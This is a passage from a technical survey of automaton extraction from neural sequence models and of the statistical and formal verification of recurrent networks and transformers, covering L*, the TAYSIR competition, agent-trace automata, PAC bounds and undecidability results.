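The results are harder to interpret where the transformer failed. The transformer trained to recognize binary multiples of 3 classified 48% of strings correctly. The recurrent network agreed with it on 65% of strings, and the DFA agreed with it on 69%. Zhang and colleagues found that such DFAs had around 30 states, although the intended languages need fewer than ten, and took this as evidence that the transformer had memorized strings instead of learning the rule. But L* learned those states from the recurrent network, which disagreed with the transformer on about a third of the strings,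 so some of the states may describe the recurrent network's behavior but not the transformer's. The DFA's 69% fidelity also can't be judged against a 50% baseline, because the test strings were balanced between members and non-members of the language, not between strings the transformer accepted and rejected. If the transformer accepts 69% of them, an automaton that accepts everything also has a fidelity of 69%.

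The results were strangest for Parity, the language of binary strings with an odd number of 1s. The recurrent network agreed with the transformer on 50% of strings, but the DFA extracted from the recurrent network agreed with the transformer on 99.6%. The DFA must therefore have disagreed with the recurrent network on about half the strings. Possibly the transformer gave nearly every string the same answer, and L* stopped early at a trivial automaton that happened to give that answer too.

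Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin prove that, for some languages, the smallest recurrent network that is an equivalent surrogate for a transformer is exponentially larger than the transformer.

### The last activations as the state

Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, use the transformer's activations just before its output layer as the state, and do not use the stand-in. A transformer computes this vector from the whole string rather than by updating the previous vector, as a recurrent network does, but the partitioning search still works because it needs only a vector for each string. To extract Moore machines, they fill the L* table with labels from a finite set instead of 0s and 1s.

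They trained one-layer transformers with vectors of 16 numbers on 10,000 strings of length 32, and tested them on 1,000 strings of length 100. The network had to name the state of the target machine after each symbol. They trained three networks per language and stopped each extraction after 30 seconds. Accuracy and fidelity in the table are averages over the last ten positions of the test strings:

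| Language | Transformer's accuracy | Machine's fidelity | Target recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1s | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| Starts with 1 | 65.0% | 65.0% | 2 of 3 |
| Repetitions of 01 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 3 of 3 |
| Balanced, nesting depth up to 2 | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| Position on a line of 2 squares | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| Position on a line of 3 squares | 95.0% | 95.0% | 3 of 3 |
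| Parity | 45.8% | 49.6% | 2 of 3 |

An extraction can recover the target machine without accurately describing the network. On Parity, two of the three extractions returned the correct two-state machine, although the transformers did no better than guessing on strings of length 100. The transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average, and the search, which starts from short strings, ended before it found one. The third extraction found counterexamples and kept adding states until it ran out of time, but its large, unfinished machine was the more faithful surrogate. The fidelity of the two correct machines equals the accuracy of their networks, so the gain in average fidelity over average accuracy comes entirely from the third machine, whose fidelity must have been about 11 percentage points higher than the target machine's.

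Another risk of using activations as states is that the extracted transitions can look plausible even when the network has not learned them. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) measures this risk by training small transformers on sequences from a random process with four hidden states, grouping their activations into four clusters, and comparing the transitions between clusters with the true ones. When the symbols revealed the hidden state clearly, the error was 0.114 for trained transformers, 0.120 for an untrained one, and 0.379 after shuffling the cluster labels. When the symbols were less informative, training reduced the error from 0.271 to 0.221. When they revealed very little, clustering did no better than shuffled labels. Plausible transitions are therefore evidence that the network learned them only if an untrained network gives worse ones.

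### Perfect scores for the wrong language

Adriaensen and Maene also used extraction to examine sequence accuracy, a common way of scoring such networks. After each symbol, the network predicts which symbols may come next and whether the string may end. A string counts as accepted if the network allowed each of its symbols in turn and then the end.

The correct machine for the language of repetitions of 01 has a state where a 0 or the end may follow, a state where only a 1 may follow, and a garbage state for strings that have already gone wrong, where nothing may follow. Suppose the garbage state is removed and a wrong symbol leaves the machine where it is. The resulting two-state machine still marks the first error in any string as invalid, such as the opening 1 in 101. The string then counts as rejected, so sequence accuracy is 100%. But after that opening 1, the machine still allows a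 0 or the end. Judged by its label after the whole string, it accepts 1, 101 and infinitely many other strings outside the language.

Networks trained only on accepted strings learn machines without a garbage state, because those strings never reach it. For the language of strings made only of 1s, the transformers' accuracy on the long test strings fell to 0%, while the extracted machines matched the transformers perfectly. The extracted machines were the target without its garbage state, which leaves a single state that accepts every string.

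### Testing the automaton a transformer implies

When the correct automaton is known, one can test a transformer against it without extracting anything. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) bases two such tests on the Myhill–Nerode principle. A continuation counts as allowed if the model gives each of its tokens a probability above 0.01. In the compression test, the model must allow the same continuations after two prefixes that lead to the same state. In the distinction test, the two prefixes lead to different states, and the continuations the model allows after one but not the other must match the automaton's.

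A model can do almost perfectly on next-token tests without learning anything about the underlying state. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a model that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states, because a move is illegal only when the chosen column is full.

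Their main experiment used turn-by-turn directions for journeys in Manhattan. The correct automaton has about 21 million states, one for each pair of current intersection and destination. They trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters on three kinds of route:

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
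| Shortest paths | 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with noisy distances | 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Precision measures what share of the model's distinctions between two prefixes are correct, and recall measures what share of the correct distinctions the model makes. The compression test is strict, since a pair of prefixes scores 0 if the model allows even one continuation after one prefix but not the other. The low scores still corresponded to a practical weakness. When the researchers replaced 1% of the turns with the legal turn the model ranked lowest, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path model fell from 99% to 66%. When they replaced 10%, it fell to 6%, while the random-walk model kept producing valid routes.

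Large language models showed the same pattern on seating puzzles with three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression.

These tests show that a transformer has not learned the intended automaton, but it may still behave like a different one. That automaton would probably be much larger, since it would need a state for every extra distinction the transformer makes.

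### From attention to a weighted automaton

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) attempts a mathematical reduction instead of an experiment. It rewrites a one-layer transformer as a recurrent network, then applies spectral extraction to that network.

Attention compares a query vector q, computed from the current symbol, with a key vector kᵢ for each symbol so far. Each symbol also has a value vector vᵢ. The output is the average of the values, with weights e^(q·kᵢ). One can compute this average in a single pass by storing two things, the logarithm g of the total weight so far and the average f so far. For each new symbol, let p be its share of the new total weight. The update is then

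fᵢ = p vᵢ + (1 − p) fᵢ₋₁.

Suppose two symbols have weights 1 and 3 and values 8 and 4. After the first symbol, the total weight is 1 and f is 8. The second symbol's share is 3/4, so f becomes 3/4 × 4 + 1/4 × 8 = 5, which is the correct average. The published construction then divides by the total weight again, which would give 1.25, and omitting that division corrects the error.

The query is a more serious problem because it comes from the last symbol of the string, but the recurrence uses it from the first symbol on. The construction therefore works only for one fixed query vector. A single layer without position information could be handled by running a separate recurrence for every possible last symbol, but with 50,000 tokens and vectors of 768 numbers, the state would hold about 38 million numbers. In deeper layers, the query depends on the whole preceding text, so there is no fixed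 list of queries for which to set up recurrences in advance.

The recurrent network is also not yet a weighted automaton, and in general no weighted automaton is equivalent to it. For example, if all the weights are equal and the symbols a and b have values 1 and 0, the output after i a's and j b's is the fraction of a's, i/(i + j). The matrix of these values has unbounded rank as i and j grow, so no weighted automaton with finitely many states can reproduce them.

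Agarwal and colleagues therefore approximate. They choose a maximum length θ, fill a Hankel matrix using all strings up to that length as prefixes and suffixes, and keep its r largest singular values. Their error bound compares the automaton with a target distribution over strings, summing the absolute differences in probability, and has three parts:

- ε, the recurrent network's own distance from the target
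- γ, the automaton's distance from the recurrent network on strings of up to θ symbols
- 2δ, where δ is the target's total probability for longer strings

The total error is at most ε + γ + 2δ. The 2δ term is valid only if the automaton also assigns little weight to longer strings, which truncating the matrix does not ensure.

Their second contribution is an identity test that uses only samples of a model's output to check whether the model's distribution is close to that of a known weighted automaton. The test sets a length θ that the automaton's strings rarely exceed, rejects the model if too many of its samples are longer than θ, and compares the remaining samples with the automaton's probabilities. The theorem states that the test gives the correct result both below and above a single distance ε, but no finite sample can reliably distinguish distances just below ε from those just above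 it. The procedure used for the short strings separates distances below ε/3 from distances above ε, so a realistic guarantee would leave distances between ε/3 and ε undecided.

Both methods require too much computation for real language models. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion two-token prefixes, so at θ = 2 the Hankel matrix has more than 6 × 10^18 entries. The method needs another matrix of that size for every token. The identity test would need on the order of 100 million samples at θ = 2 and 4 trillion at θ = 3. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge the exponential growth and did not implement either method.

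### The TAYSIR competition

The broadest comparison of working methods is still a 2023 competition, described in *TAYSIR Competition* (Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues, 2023). Participants received trained networks and were asked for simpler models that reproduced their outputs. Half of the score depended on agreement with the network, and the rest on memory and running time. One track had 11 networks that classify strings, and the other had 10 language models. More than 40 teams registered, and seven submitted surrogates. Only one network in each track was a transformer, so the results are mostly about recurrent networks.

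The classifying transformer had only one layer and vectors of 12 numbers, and it had learned an artificial language over 64 symbols. The winners, Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig, extracted a two-state DFA that made no errors on the organizers' test set (*Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*, 2023). The runners-up, Mayr, Yovine and colleagues, also extracted a two-state DFA, using 129 membership queries in 16 seconds (*Results of Neural-Checker Toolbox in Taysir 2023 Competition*, 2023).

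The transformer in the other track had eight layers and had learned to predict English verbs letter by letter. Muškardin and colleagues sorted its output probabilities into 20 intervals and learned a Moore machine whose states are labeled with those intervals. The machine had 1,412 states, and its squared error was only 28% below that of the organizers' simple spectral baseline. The runners-up used 218 states and improved on the baseline by 8%.

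Mayr and colleagues tested their automata on random samples, with ε and δ both set to 0.01. Six of their classifier surrogates passed, including the one for the transformer, but none of their language-model surrogates did. A pass can reveal little about a network, as an LSTM in the first track shows. Their two-state automaton for it passed on random strings of length 22. Muškardin and colleagues extracted an 18-state automaton from the same network, and stronger tests then turned up many more counterexamples. Both automata were wrong on at most 0.002% of strings in the organizers' test set, so the network's irregular behaviour lay almost entirely outside the strings used for scoring.

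For some networks, no team submitted a good surrogate. On one that separates enzymes from other proteins, the best submission did barely better than an automaton that rejects every string, which disagreed with the network on 32.7% of strings.

### Automata from agents' action traces

A language-model agent carries out a task by calling tools, such as a search function or a code editor, and leaves a log of its steps. One can build an automaton from these logs without examining the network. The automaton's alphabet then consists of a few dozen kinds of action instead of tens of thousands of tokens.

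*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) builds an automaton from the agent traces in each of twelve public datasets. The method reduces each message to an activity, usually the name of the tool called, and puts all the sequences into a prefix tree. It then merges all nodes reached by the same activity and drops most transitions seen only once. Each automaton has one state per activity plus a start state, for a total of 7 to 43 states depending on the dataset, and takes at most about a tenth of a second to build.

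For example, the single trace "user, search, edit, search, execute" gives a machine with five states. This machine also accepts "user, search, execute" and traces that alternate between searching and editing any number of times, even if the agent would never produce them. Its state records only the last activity, so it cannot represent a rule that the agent must check a customer's identity before issuing a refund if the check can happen many steps earlier.

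On new traces from the same datasets, the machines could follow at least 99.7% of the steps on average. On the eight datasets tested, they rejected all random traces and at least 99.9% of shuffled ones. Cho and colleagues also built a single machine from the traces of four language models on a customer-service benchmark, and it could follow all four models' traces perfectly. They take this as evidence that the tools and tasks shape the sequence of actions more than the model does. That is plausible, but the test is easy to pass because the machine can, by construction, follow every trace used to build it, apart from the rare transitions it drops.

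Such a machine summarizes observed behaviour and provides no guarantee about unobserved runs. Cho and colleagues calculate that about 693 independent traces are enough to see all 51 transitions of one coding agent with 95% confidence, if each occurs in at least 1% of traces. By the same formula, transitions that occur in one trace in 10,000 would require about 69,000 traces. The method also usually deletes a transition seen only once, so a rare transition may be missing from the machine even if it appears in the logs. That is reasonable for summarizing typical behaviour, but an auditor looking for a single destructive action would want to keep such transitions.

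The machines are more useful for prediction. Cho and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a task would fail, using statistics for each state, such as error rates and message lengths, and a measure of how unusual each transition was. Its AUC was as high as 0.94 on the telecom part of the customer-service benchmark and 0.80 for the coding agent. Whether the machine could follow a trace did not help predict failure, with an AUC of about 0.5.

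They also built a simple monitor that flags runs in progress as likely to fail. For the coding agent, it flagged runs after 32% of their length on average and had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.904. But 84% of that agent's runs fail, so flagging every run would score higher, at 0.914. Ranking the runs by risk a quarter of the way through gave an AUC of 0.66, which is better than chance but too low to stop runs automatically without losing many that would have succeeded.

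*ATLAS* (2026) applies a related idea to agents that test computer systems for security holes. A language model sorts the agent's actions and observations into categories, and an automata-learning algorithm then builds a Markov chain, a state machine with a probability on each transition. The method can handle logs without neat tool names, but any conclusion drawn from the chain also depends on whether the language model sorted the steps correctly.

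## Checking a property on the automaton and on the network

A network can be verified by extracting an automaton from it and model-checking the automaton against the specification, but Khmelnitsky and colleagues point out that either result can be wrong for the network. If the check finds a forbidden string that the automaton accepts, the counterexample may be spurious, because the network itself may reject that string. If the check finds no such string, the verdict "satisfied" is reliable only to the extent that the automaton matches the network.

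Running the network once on a counterexample shows whether it is spurious, but the result covers only that string, and an automaton with one wrong transition can accept infinitely many forbidden strings. Mayr and colleagues encountered this problem with an LSTM that had learned which sequences of actions a car's cruise controller allows. Their specification required an acceleration before each braking, with no other braking in between. At two accuracy settings, seven of ten extractions finished within 200 seconds, and five of the seven automata violated the specification. The network rejected every counterexample that the model checker returned. The researchers then drew two million random strings for each of the five automata and found no violation that both the network and the automaton accepted. The evidence that the network obeyed the specification therefore came only from random testing.

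A spurious counterexample is still useful because it is a string on which the automaton and the network disagree, which is what L* needs from an equivalence query.

### Letting the specification guide the learning

Khmelnitsky and colleagues build on this in property-directed verification, which adapts an older method for testing finite-state systems. They run L* on the network R and compare each hypothesis H with the specification A as soon as L* proposes it:

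1. A model checker decides whether H accepts any string that A forbids.
2. If it finds such a string, they run the network on it. If the network accepts the string, they have a real violation and stop. If the network rejects it, L* uses the string to correct H, and the procedure returns to step 1 with the next hypothesis.
3. If H accepts no forbidden string, they draw random strings and look for one that the network accepts and H rejects. If they find one, L* uses it to correct H. If they find none, the verdict is "satisfied".

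Step 3 ignores strings that H accepts and the network rejects, because an over-approximation is enough for a safety claim.

Suppose L* is run on the network that should reject every string containing 11 but rejects only those containing 111. It first queries the empty string, 0 and 1. The network accepts all three, so the first hypothesis accepts everything. The model checker returns 11, the shortest forbidden string, and the network accepts it. This is a real violation, found after four runs of the network, whereas a complete extraction would first have to build a four-state automaton. A network that had learned the language correctly would reject 11, and L* would use that string to build the correct three-state automaton. That automaton accepts no forbidden string, so the outcome would depend on the random test.

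The guarantee behind a "satisfied" verdict is a one-sided version of the one for PAC surrogates that pass a model check. H rejects every string that A forbids, so every violation is a string that the network accepts and H rejects:

L(R) \ L(A) ⊆ L(R) \ L(H).

If the random test shows with confidence 1 − γ that the set on the right has probability below ε, then the violations also have probability below ε, with the same confidence.

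Khmelnitsky and colleagues take the size of the random test from Hoeffding's inequality. It states that the frequency observed in n independent draws differs from the true probability by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to γ gives

n = ln(2/γ) / (2ε²).

The 2020 preprint swaps ε and γ in the formula. The later conference version, *Property-Directed Verification and Robustness Certification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues), gives the correct formula. The error did not affect the experiments because they set both parameters to 0.0005.

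At those values the formula requires 16.6 million strings, but the researchers used Angluin's growing sample, which starts at about 16,600. The smaller number suffices because the test passes only if it finds no disagreement. Hoeffding's inequality also covers tests that tolerate a few disagreements, and *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences (Technical Report)* uses it that way. For example, if at most 230 of 23,026 random strings show a disagreement, the true rate of agreement is at least 98%, with 99% confidence. Tolerating some disagreement is reasonable for a surrogate meant to describe a network, but there is no reason to tolerate a violation that a safety check has already found.

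Learning an automaton does not strengthen a "satisfied" verdict, because testing the network directly against the specification on the same number of random strings without finding a violation gives the same bound on the probability of violations. The case for property-directed verification therefore depends on how well it finds violations.

### The experiment on 138 specifications

Khmelnitsky and colleagues generated 30 random DFAs with up to 30 states over five letters and trained an LSTM on each, keeping only networks with more than 95% training accuracy. They made specifications by turning some of a DFA's rejecting states into accepting ones. Each specification accepts every word in the language the network had to learn, plus some others, so any violation is a real mistake by the network. They limited each run to ten minutes.

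| Method | Violations found, of 138 | Average time (s) | Average length of counterexample | Average queries to the network | Average states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property-directed verification | 109 | 21 | 11 | 28,318 | 26 |
| Random testing | 122 | 92 | 111 | 286,063 | – |
| Extract, then check | 30 | 444 | 7 | 3,701,916 | 319 |

Extraction followed by checking did worst by far. It spent most of its time refining details of the network's behaviour that were irrelevant to the specification. Property-directed verification was over four times as fast as random testing and returned counterexamples a tenth as long, but it found fewer violations.

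A network can also receive a "satisfied" verdict and still violate the specification. Property-directed verification found no violation for 29 specifications, but random testing found one for at least 13 of these. The average running time of 21 seconds allows at most four timeouts, so at least nine of the 13 were "satisfied" verdicts. The theorem permits this because it only limits the total probability of violations to 0.0005, and random testing drew enough strings to find rarer ones.

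### Faulty loops

An automaton can also help find a family of counterexamples from a single one. In one case, the procedure found that a network wrongly accepted abcee. In the hypothesis automaton, abce led from the start state back to the start state. Khmelnitsky and colleagues therefore tested strings that repeat abce n times and end with one more e. The network wrongly accepted these strings for every n from 1 to 100.

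They automated the search by combining the hypothesis and the specification into one automaton that tracks the states of both. For each prefix of a counterexample, they looked for loops at the state the prefix reaches, inserted a loop between 1 and 100 times, and ran the resulting strings on the network. If more than 20 of these strings violated the specification, they reported a "faulty flow". They found one for 81 of the 109 counterexamples.

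The threshold is lenient, and a network with infinitely many hidden states may behave differently at the 101st repetition. But each reported string is a confirmed error, and a repeating pattern is a better clue to what the network failed to learn than a random string of 111 letters. It also reveals errors on strings several hundred symbols long, which a random test may rarely draw.

### Contact sequences

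The second set of tests used records of who met whom, and when, in places such as a hospital, a school and a workplace. Khmelnitsky and colleagues trained seven networks to recognize possible chains of infection, in which each meeting happens after the previous one. The networks averaged 99% accuracy on test data. The specification ignored the times and required only that each person in the chain had met the next at some point.

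All three methods found violations in all seven networks. Property-directed verification took 0.4 seconds on average and random testing 0.5, while extraction followed by checking took almost 11 minutes. Property-directed verification found the errors using hypotheses with two states, while the complete extractions averaged 124 states.

Its counterexamples all consisted of two people. The researchers conclude that the networks had learned contacts that never took place. That may be right, but the training paths had lengths from 5 to 15, so a mistake on a pair may just reflect how the network handles inputs shorter than any in its training data. Random testing found some longer violations, including one of length 7 for the hospital, which is stronger evidence of a fault at the lengths the network was trained on.

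### Robustness as a specification

The conference version also treats robustness as a property to check. Given a string w that the network accepts, the specification requires the network to accept every string within distance r of w. A finite automaton can recognize this neighbourhood if distance is the number of substitutions, or of insertions, deletions and substitutions combined. The procedure then runs as before with the network's outputs inverted, so it searches for a nearby string that the network rejects.

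The journal version, *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2022), describes the tests in more detail. They used strings of 50 to 500 symbols, distances from 1 to 5, and ε and γ of 0.01. On two simple languages, property-directed verification took 15.7 seconds on average, compared with 24.0 and 32.5 seconds for two kinds of random testing. Every network had reached 100% accuracy and every method reported all the networks robust, so the experiment compares the methods' speed but not their ability to find adversarial strings.

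A network can also meet the definition of robustness around w while misclassifying every nearby string, because the definition only requires the misclassified nearby strings to have a total probability below ε under a distribution over all strings. With two equally likely symbols, for example, about 2.4 million strings lie within five substitutions of a given 50-symbol string, but their total probability is at most about 2 in a billion, far below an ε of 0.01. The bound becomes informative only if the test strings come from the neighbourhood itself, as they did in the two random-testing methods.

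### Learning the violations directly

*On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, Visca and Yovine, 2020) introduced a method that doesn't use a model checker. It applies L* to the set of violations, the strings that the network accepts and the property forbids, rather than to the network's language. To answer a membership query, it runs the network on the string, evaluates the property on it, and combines the two answers. The property can therefore be anything that a program can evaluate on one string at a time, including a context-free grammar or a second network.

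If the learned automaton accepts some string, the network certainly violates the property, because L* makes a state accepting only if its table contains a 1, which records a string that the network accepted in violation of the property. Only these recorded strings are certain violations. The automaton is an approximation, so other strings it accepts may not be violations. If the automaton accepts nothing and passes its random test, violations have a probability below ε with confidence 1 − δ.

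If the automaton accepts nothing, the algorithm also never found a violation, since a single one would have put a 1 in the table. The run then consists of a few initial queries and one random test, and the bound comes entirely from the test. This is why the method is so fast when a property holds. On the cruise controller, every run returned "satisfied" in under a second.

When a property fails, the learned automaton can help explain why. Mayr and colleagues trained a network on sequences of actions from an online shop and deliberately included sequences that broke two rules, one against buying with an empty cart and the other against making two purchases in a row. The method showed that the network had learned to break both. On average, it found the first violation of the empty-cart rule within four seconds and the first double purchase in 37 to 81 seconds. The automaton for the empty-cart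 rule showed that the network let a customer open a session, view the products and then buy without adding anything to the cart.

Building the complete automaton of violations took two to seven minutes on average, while extracting an automaton for the network took 8 to 36 seconds. So the set of violations can be harder to learn than the network's full behaviour. Mayr and colleagues note that an analyst who only needs to know whether the network violates the property can stop at the first 1 in the table, which marks a violation.

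The method also exposed errors that a large test set had missed. One network classified logs from the Hadoop file system as normal or anomalous. On a balanced set of 33,600 test logs, it never labeled an anomalous log as normal. Mayr and colleagues checked whether it would label every log anomalous if it contained a type of message that never occurred in the normal training logs. In every run they found logs with such messages that the network labeled normal, the first within about six seconds on average. The rule was based on their own observation of the data, not an official requirement, but the result shows that the network had not learned a distinction that its test score suggested it had.

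Another network identified TATA boxes, short stretches of DNA rich in the letters A and T that help mark where a gene's transcription starts. The property was a short program that counted letters at fixed positions. Every attempt to extract an automaton from the network ran out of time. Checking the property directly on the network took about 14 minutes at the strictest setting and found no violation in 106,000 random sequences. However, the property required only that every sequence the network accepts has a TATA box, so a network that rejected everything would also pass. Ruling that out requires checking the reverse, that the network accepts every sequence with a TATA box.

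Learning the differences between two networks works the same way. Mayr and colleagues trained one network on the fifth Tomita grammar and another on part of that language. Both passed a check that they accepted only strings from the grammar. The researchers then applied L* to the strings on which the networks disagreed and got an automaton that accepted at least one string. Further inspection showed that the second network rejected the empty string, which belongs to the grammar.

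### An automaton as judge of altered strings

Changing a few pixels rarely alters what a picture shows, but changing one symbol can move a string out of a language. Adversarial testing of sequences therefore needs a way to decide whether an altered string should keep its label. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses a DFA for this. The method starts from a string that both the DFA and the network accept, then tries the strings that differ from it by one insertion, deletion or substitution. Any of these that the DFA accepts and the network rejects is an adversarial string.

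They tested strings of 200 symbols from Tomita grammars 3, 4 and 7, because on the other four grammars almost any single edit to an accepted string takes it out of the language, which leaves little to test. For most networks, at least 96% of the strings had no adversarial neighbour. The exception was a simple recurrent network on grammar 3, which requires an odd run of 1s to be followed by an even run of 0s. Only 4% of the strings this network correctly accepted were free of adversarial neighbours, even though it had learned the short training strings well. None of the strings it correctly rejected had an adversarial neighbour, which suggests that it tended to reject long strings.

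A binary string of length 200 has at most 602 neighbours at distance 1, so the check can cover all of them for each string tested, with no ε involved. This becomes impractical at larger distances, since five substitutions give more than 2.5 billion neighbours.

These tests used the true DFA of each grammar. Wang and colleagues propose using an extracted DFA when the true one is unknown. The test then measures the automaton's fidelity to the network instead of the network's correctness, since either may be wrong when they classify a string differently. After the researchers flipped four training labels, automata extracted from most networks still matched those networks on at least 89% of test strings, but agreement fell to 69% on grammar 4 and 40% on grammar 7 for a network that approximates second-order multiplication.

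### What ε hides

Counterexamples confirmed on the network are errors under any distribution. Every "satisfied" verdict above, in contrast, depends on how the analyst draws the test strings. With two equally likely symbols and a stopping probability of 0.1 before each one, a particular string of 20 symbols has probability

0.1 × (0.9/2)²⁰ ≈ 1.16 × 10⁻⁸,

or about 1 in 86 million. Suppose the network wrongly accepts just this string, and that it is the one input that would cause serious harm. A test with 16,600 strings has about 1 chance in 5,200 of including it. Even the 16.6 million strings that Hoeffding's formula requires would miss it more than four times out of five. A 95% chance of drawing it takes 258 million strings.

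At ε = 0.0005, about 43,000 different strings of length 20 could all be violations without exceeding the bound. An attacker needs only one of them and does not have to find it by random sampling.

The bound is weaker still if the network accepts few strings. If it accepts fewer than 0.05% of random strings, it meets the bound of 0.0005 even if the specification forbids every string it accepts. If it accepts 1%, up to 5% of the accepted strings may be violations. This matters for formats such as XML, since a random sequence of tags is hardly ever a valid document. An analyst can get a more useful figure by drawing random strings until the network has accepted enough of them, then testing the specification on only the accepted strings.

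### Choosing the distribution

Ideally the test strings would follow the distribution of inputs in use, but nobody knows that distribution exactly and it may change. Small differences in symbol frequencies add up over a string. Suppose two symbols are equally likely in the test but occur 60% and 40% of the time in use. A string of 20 copies of the more common symbol is then 1.2²⁰, or about 38, times as likely in use as in the test. If the test bounds the probability of a violation at 0.0005, the bound in use is therefore only about 0.019 for violating strings of up to 20 symbols. At 100 symbols the factor is over 80 million, so the test result no longer gives a meaningful bound on the probability of a violation in use.

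Mixing several sources of test strings gives some protection against relying on an unrealistic distribution. If half the strings come from recorded use and half from random symbols, a bound of ε on the mixture implies a bound of 2ε on each source. With a third source, such as strings close to known failures, and equal shares, the bound on each would be 3ε. This needs only a somewhat larger sample, and it seems a better use of computing time than lowering ε under a single distribution that nobody considers realistic.

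The choice of strings also affects how many errors a search finds. In the journal version, Khmelnitsky and colleagues compared three ways of supplying strings for step 3 of property-directed verification, using the same 138 specifications and a five-minute limit. With ordinary random strings, the search found 94 violations. With strings generated from the current hypothesis, it found 109 in less than half the time. A search that favoured strings near the network's decision boundary found only 30, perhaps because such strings need not have anything to do with the specification.

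Strings generated from the hypothesis are good for finding errors, but their distribution changes with each hypothesis, so a bound measured on them does not carry over to ordinary random strings or to the inputs the network receives in use. The final test therefore needs fresh strings from a distribution fixed beforehand.

A language model supplies part of the distribution itself, because it assigns a probability to each of its outputs. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) uses these probabilities to build a Markov chain of possible continuations for each input, dropping unlikely branches. A model checker then computes the exact probability that the chain satisfies a specification. If forbidden outputs have probability q in the chain and the dropped branches have total probability m, the model produces a forbidden output with a probability between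 q and q + m. The method still needs a population of inputs over which to combine the results. If pruning removes 1% of the remaining probability at each step, m reaches 63% after 100 tokens, which makes the interval too wide to be of much use for long outputs.

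## Why equivalence with a recurrent network cannot be certified in general

An algorithm can check in polynomial time whether two DFAs agree on every string, as Marzouk (2020) notes in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*. When a recurrent network replaces one of the DFAs, no algorithm can confirm agreement in every case where it holds, because a recurrent network with exact arithmetic can carry out any computation. Trying all strings in order of length will eventually find a disagreement if there is one, but if there is none, the search never ends.

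### A network that simulates a computer

Siegelmann and Sontag proved this in the early 1990s for networks with rational weights. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, build on their construction, which stores a whole stack of binary digits in one neuron. A stack is a list that a program can read and change only at its top. To encode it, write each 0 as the digit 1 and each 1 as the digit 3, and read the result as a fraction in base 4. A stack with a 1 on top of a 0 becomes 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. (The 2020 paper's summary uses the digits 0 and 1 themselves, which would give the stacks 1 and 10 the same number.)

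Let s be the stored number, and let σ cut a number off at 0 below and at 1 above. The stack operations are then simple arithmetic:

- Adding a 0 on top changes s to s/4 + 1/4, and adding a 1 changes it to s/4 + 3/4.
- The top digit is σ(4s − 2).
- Removing the top digit d changes s to 4s − 2d − 1.

For s = 13/16, 4s − 2 is 1.25, so the top digit is 1. Removing it leaves 1/4, which encodes a stack holding a single 0. Neurons can carry out these steps because each is a weighted sum followed at most by the cut-off σ, and σ(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), where ReLU(x) = max(0, x).

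Two stacks are enough to imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. One stack holds the tape to the left of the machine's reading head, and the other holds the rest. A fixed number of neurons can therefore run any program, with the stored numbers gaining digits as the data grow.

### Deciding equivalence would solve the halting problem

Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Marzouk and de la Higuera show that an algorithm for deciding equivalence with a recurrent network could be used to solve this problem.

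The alphabet has one symbol, a, and the automaton has one state. At each step the automaton outputs a or ends the string, each with probability 1/2, so a string of n a's has probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. The network runs the program in its hidden state, regardless of its input. One neuron has a value h that is 0 until the program stops and 1 afterward. The network uses h as the score for a and 0 as the score for the end marker, and converts the scores into probabilities using powers of 2. The probability of a is then 2ʰ/(2ʰ + 1), which is 1/2 while the program runs and 2/3 once it stops. The network and the automaton are therefore equivalent exactly when the program runs forever.

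Equivalence between a ReLU language model and a weighted or probabilistic automaton is therefore undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. This also rules out an algorithm for computing any distance between the two, because a distance is zero exactly when they are equivalent.

Bollig proves a similar result for networks that accept or reject strings, using the hidden vector to store the state probabilities of a probabilistic automaton. No algorithm can decide whether such a network accepts any string, so none can decide whether it is equivalent to a one-state DFA that rejects everything. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) extends undecidability to properties of the function a network computes, such as robustness to small input changes. The result is a version of Rice's theorem, which establishes the same for computer programs.

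These theorems rule out an algorithm that works for all networks, but equivalence may still be provable for a particular one. For example, a few lines of arithmetic prove that the two-number network with exact weights matches its three-state automaton. The networks in the halting argument are also hand-built, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that training produces similar ones.

### Settling for an approximate distance

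Marzouk and de la Higuera obtain a positive result for *consistent* language models, which give every string a nonnegative probability and whose probabilities for all finite strings add up to 1. A network can break the second condition even if its next-symbol probabilities are valid at every step. For example, if the probability of ending is 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, all finite strings together have probability 1/2, and strings that never end have the other 1/2.

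For a consistent network and a consistent automaton, an algorithm can decide whether the two models assign any string probabilities that differ by more than a chosen c. It compares the two probabilities of each string in turn until the strings it has checked have a total probability of at least 1 − c under both models. Each remaining string then has a probability of at most c under either model, so its two probabilities cannot differ by more than c.

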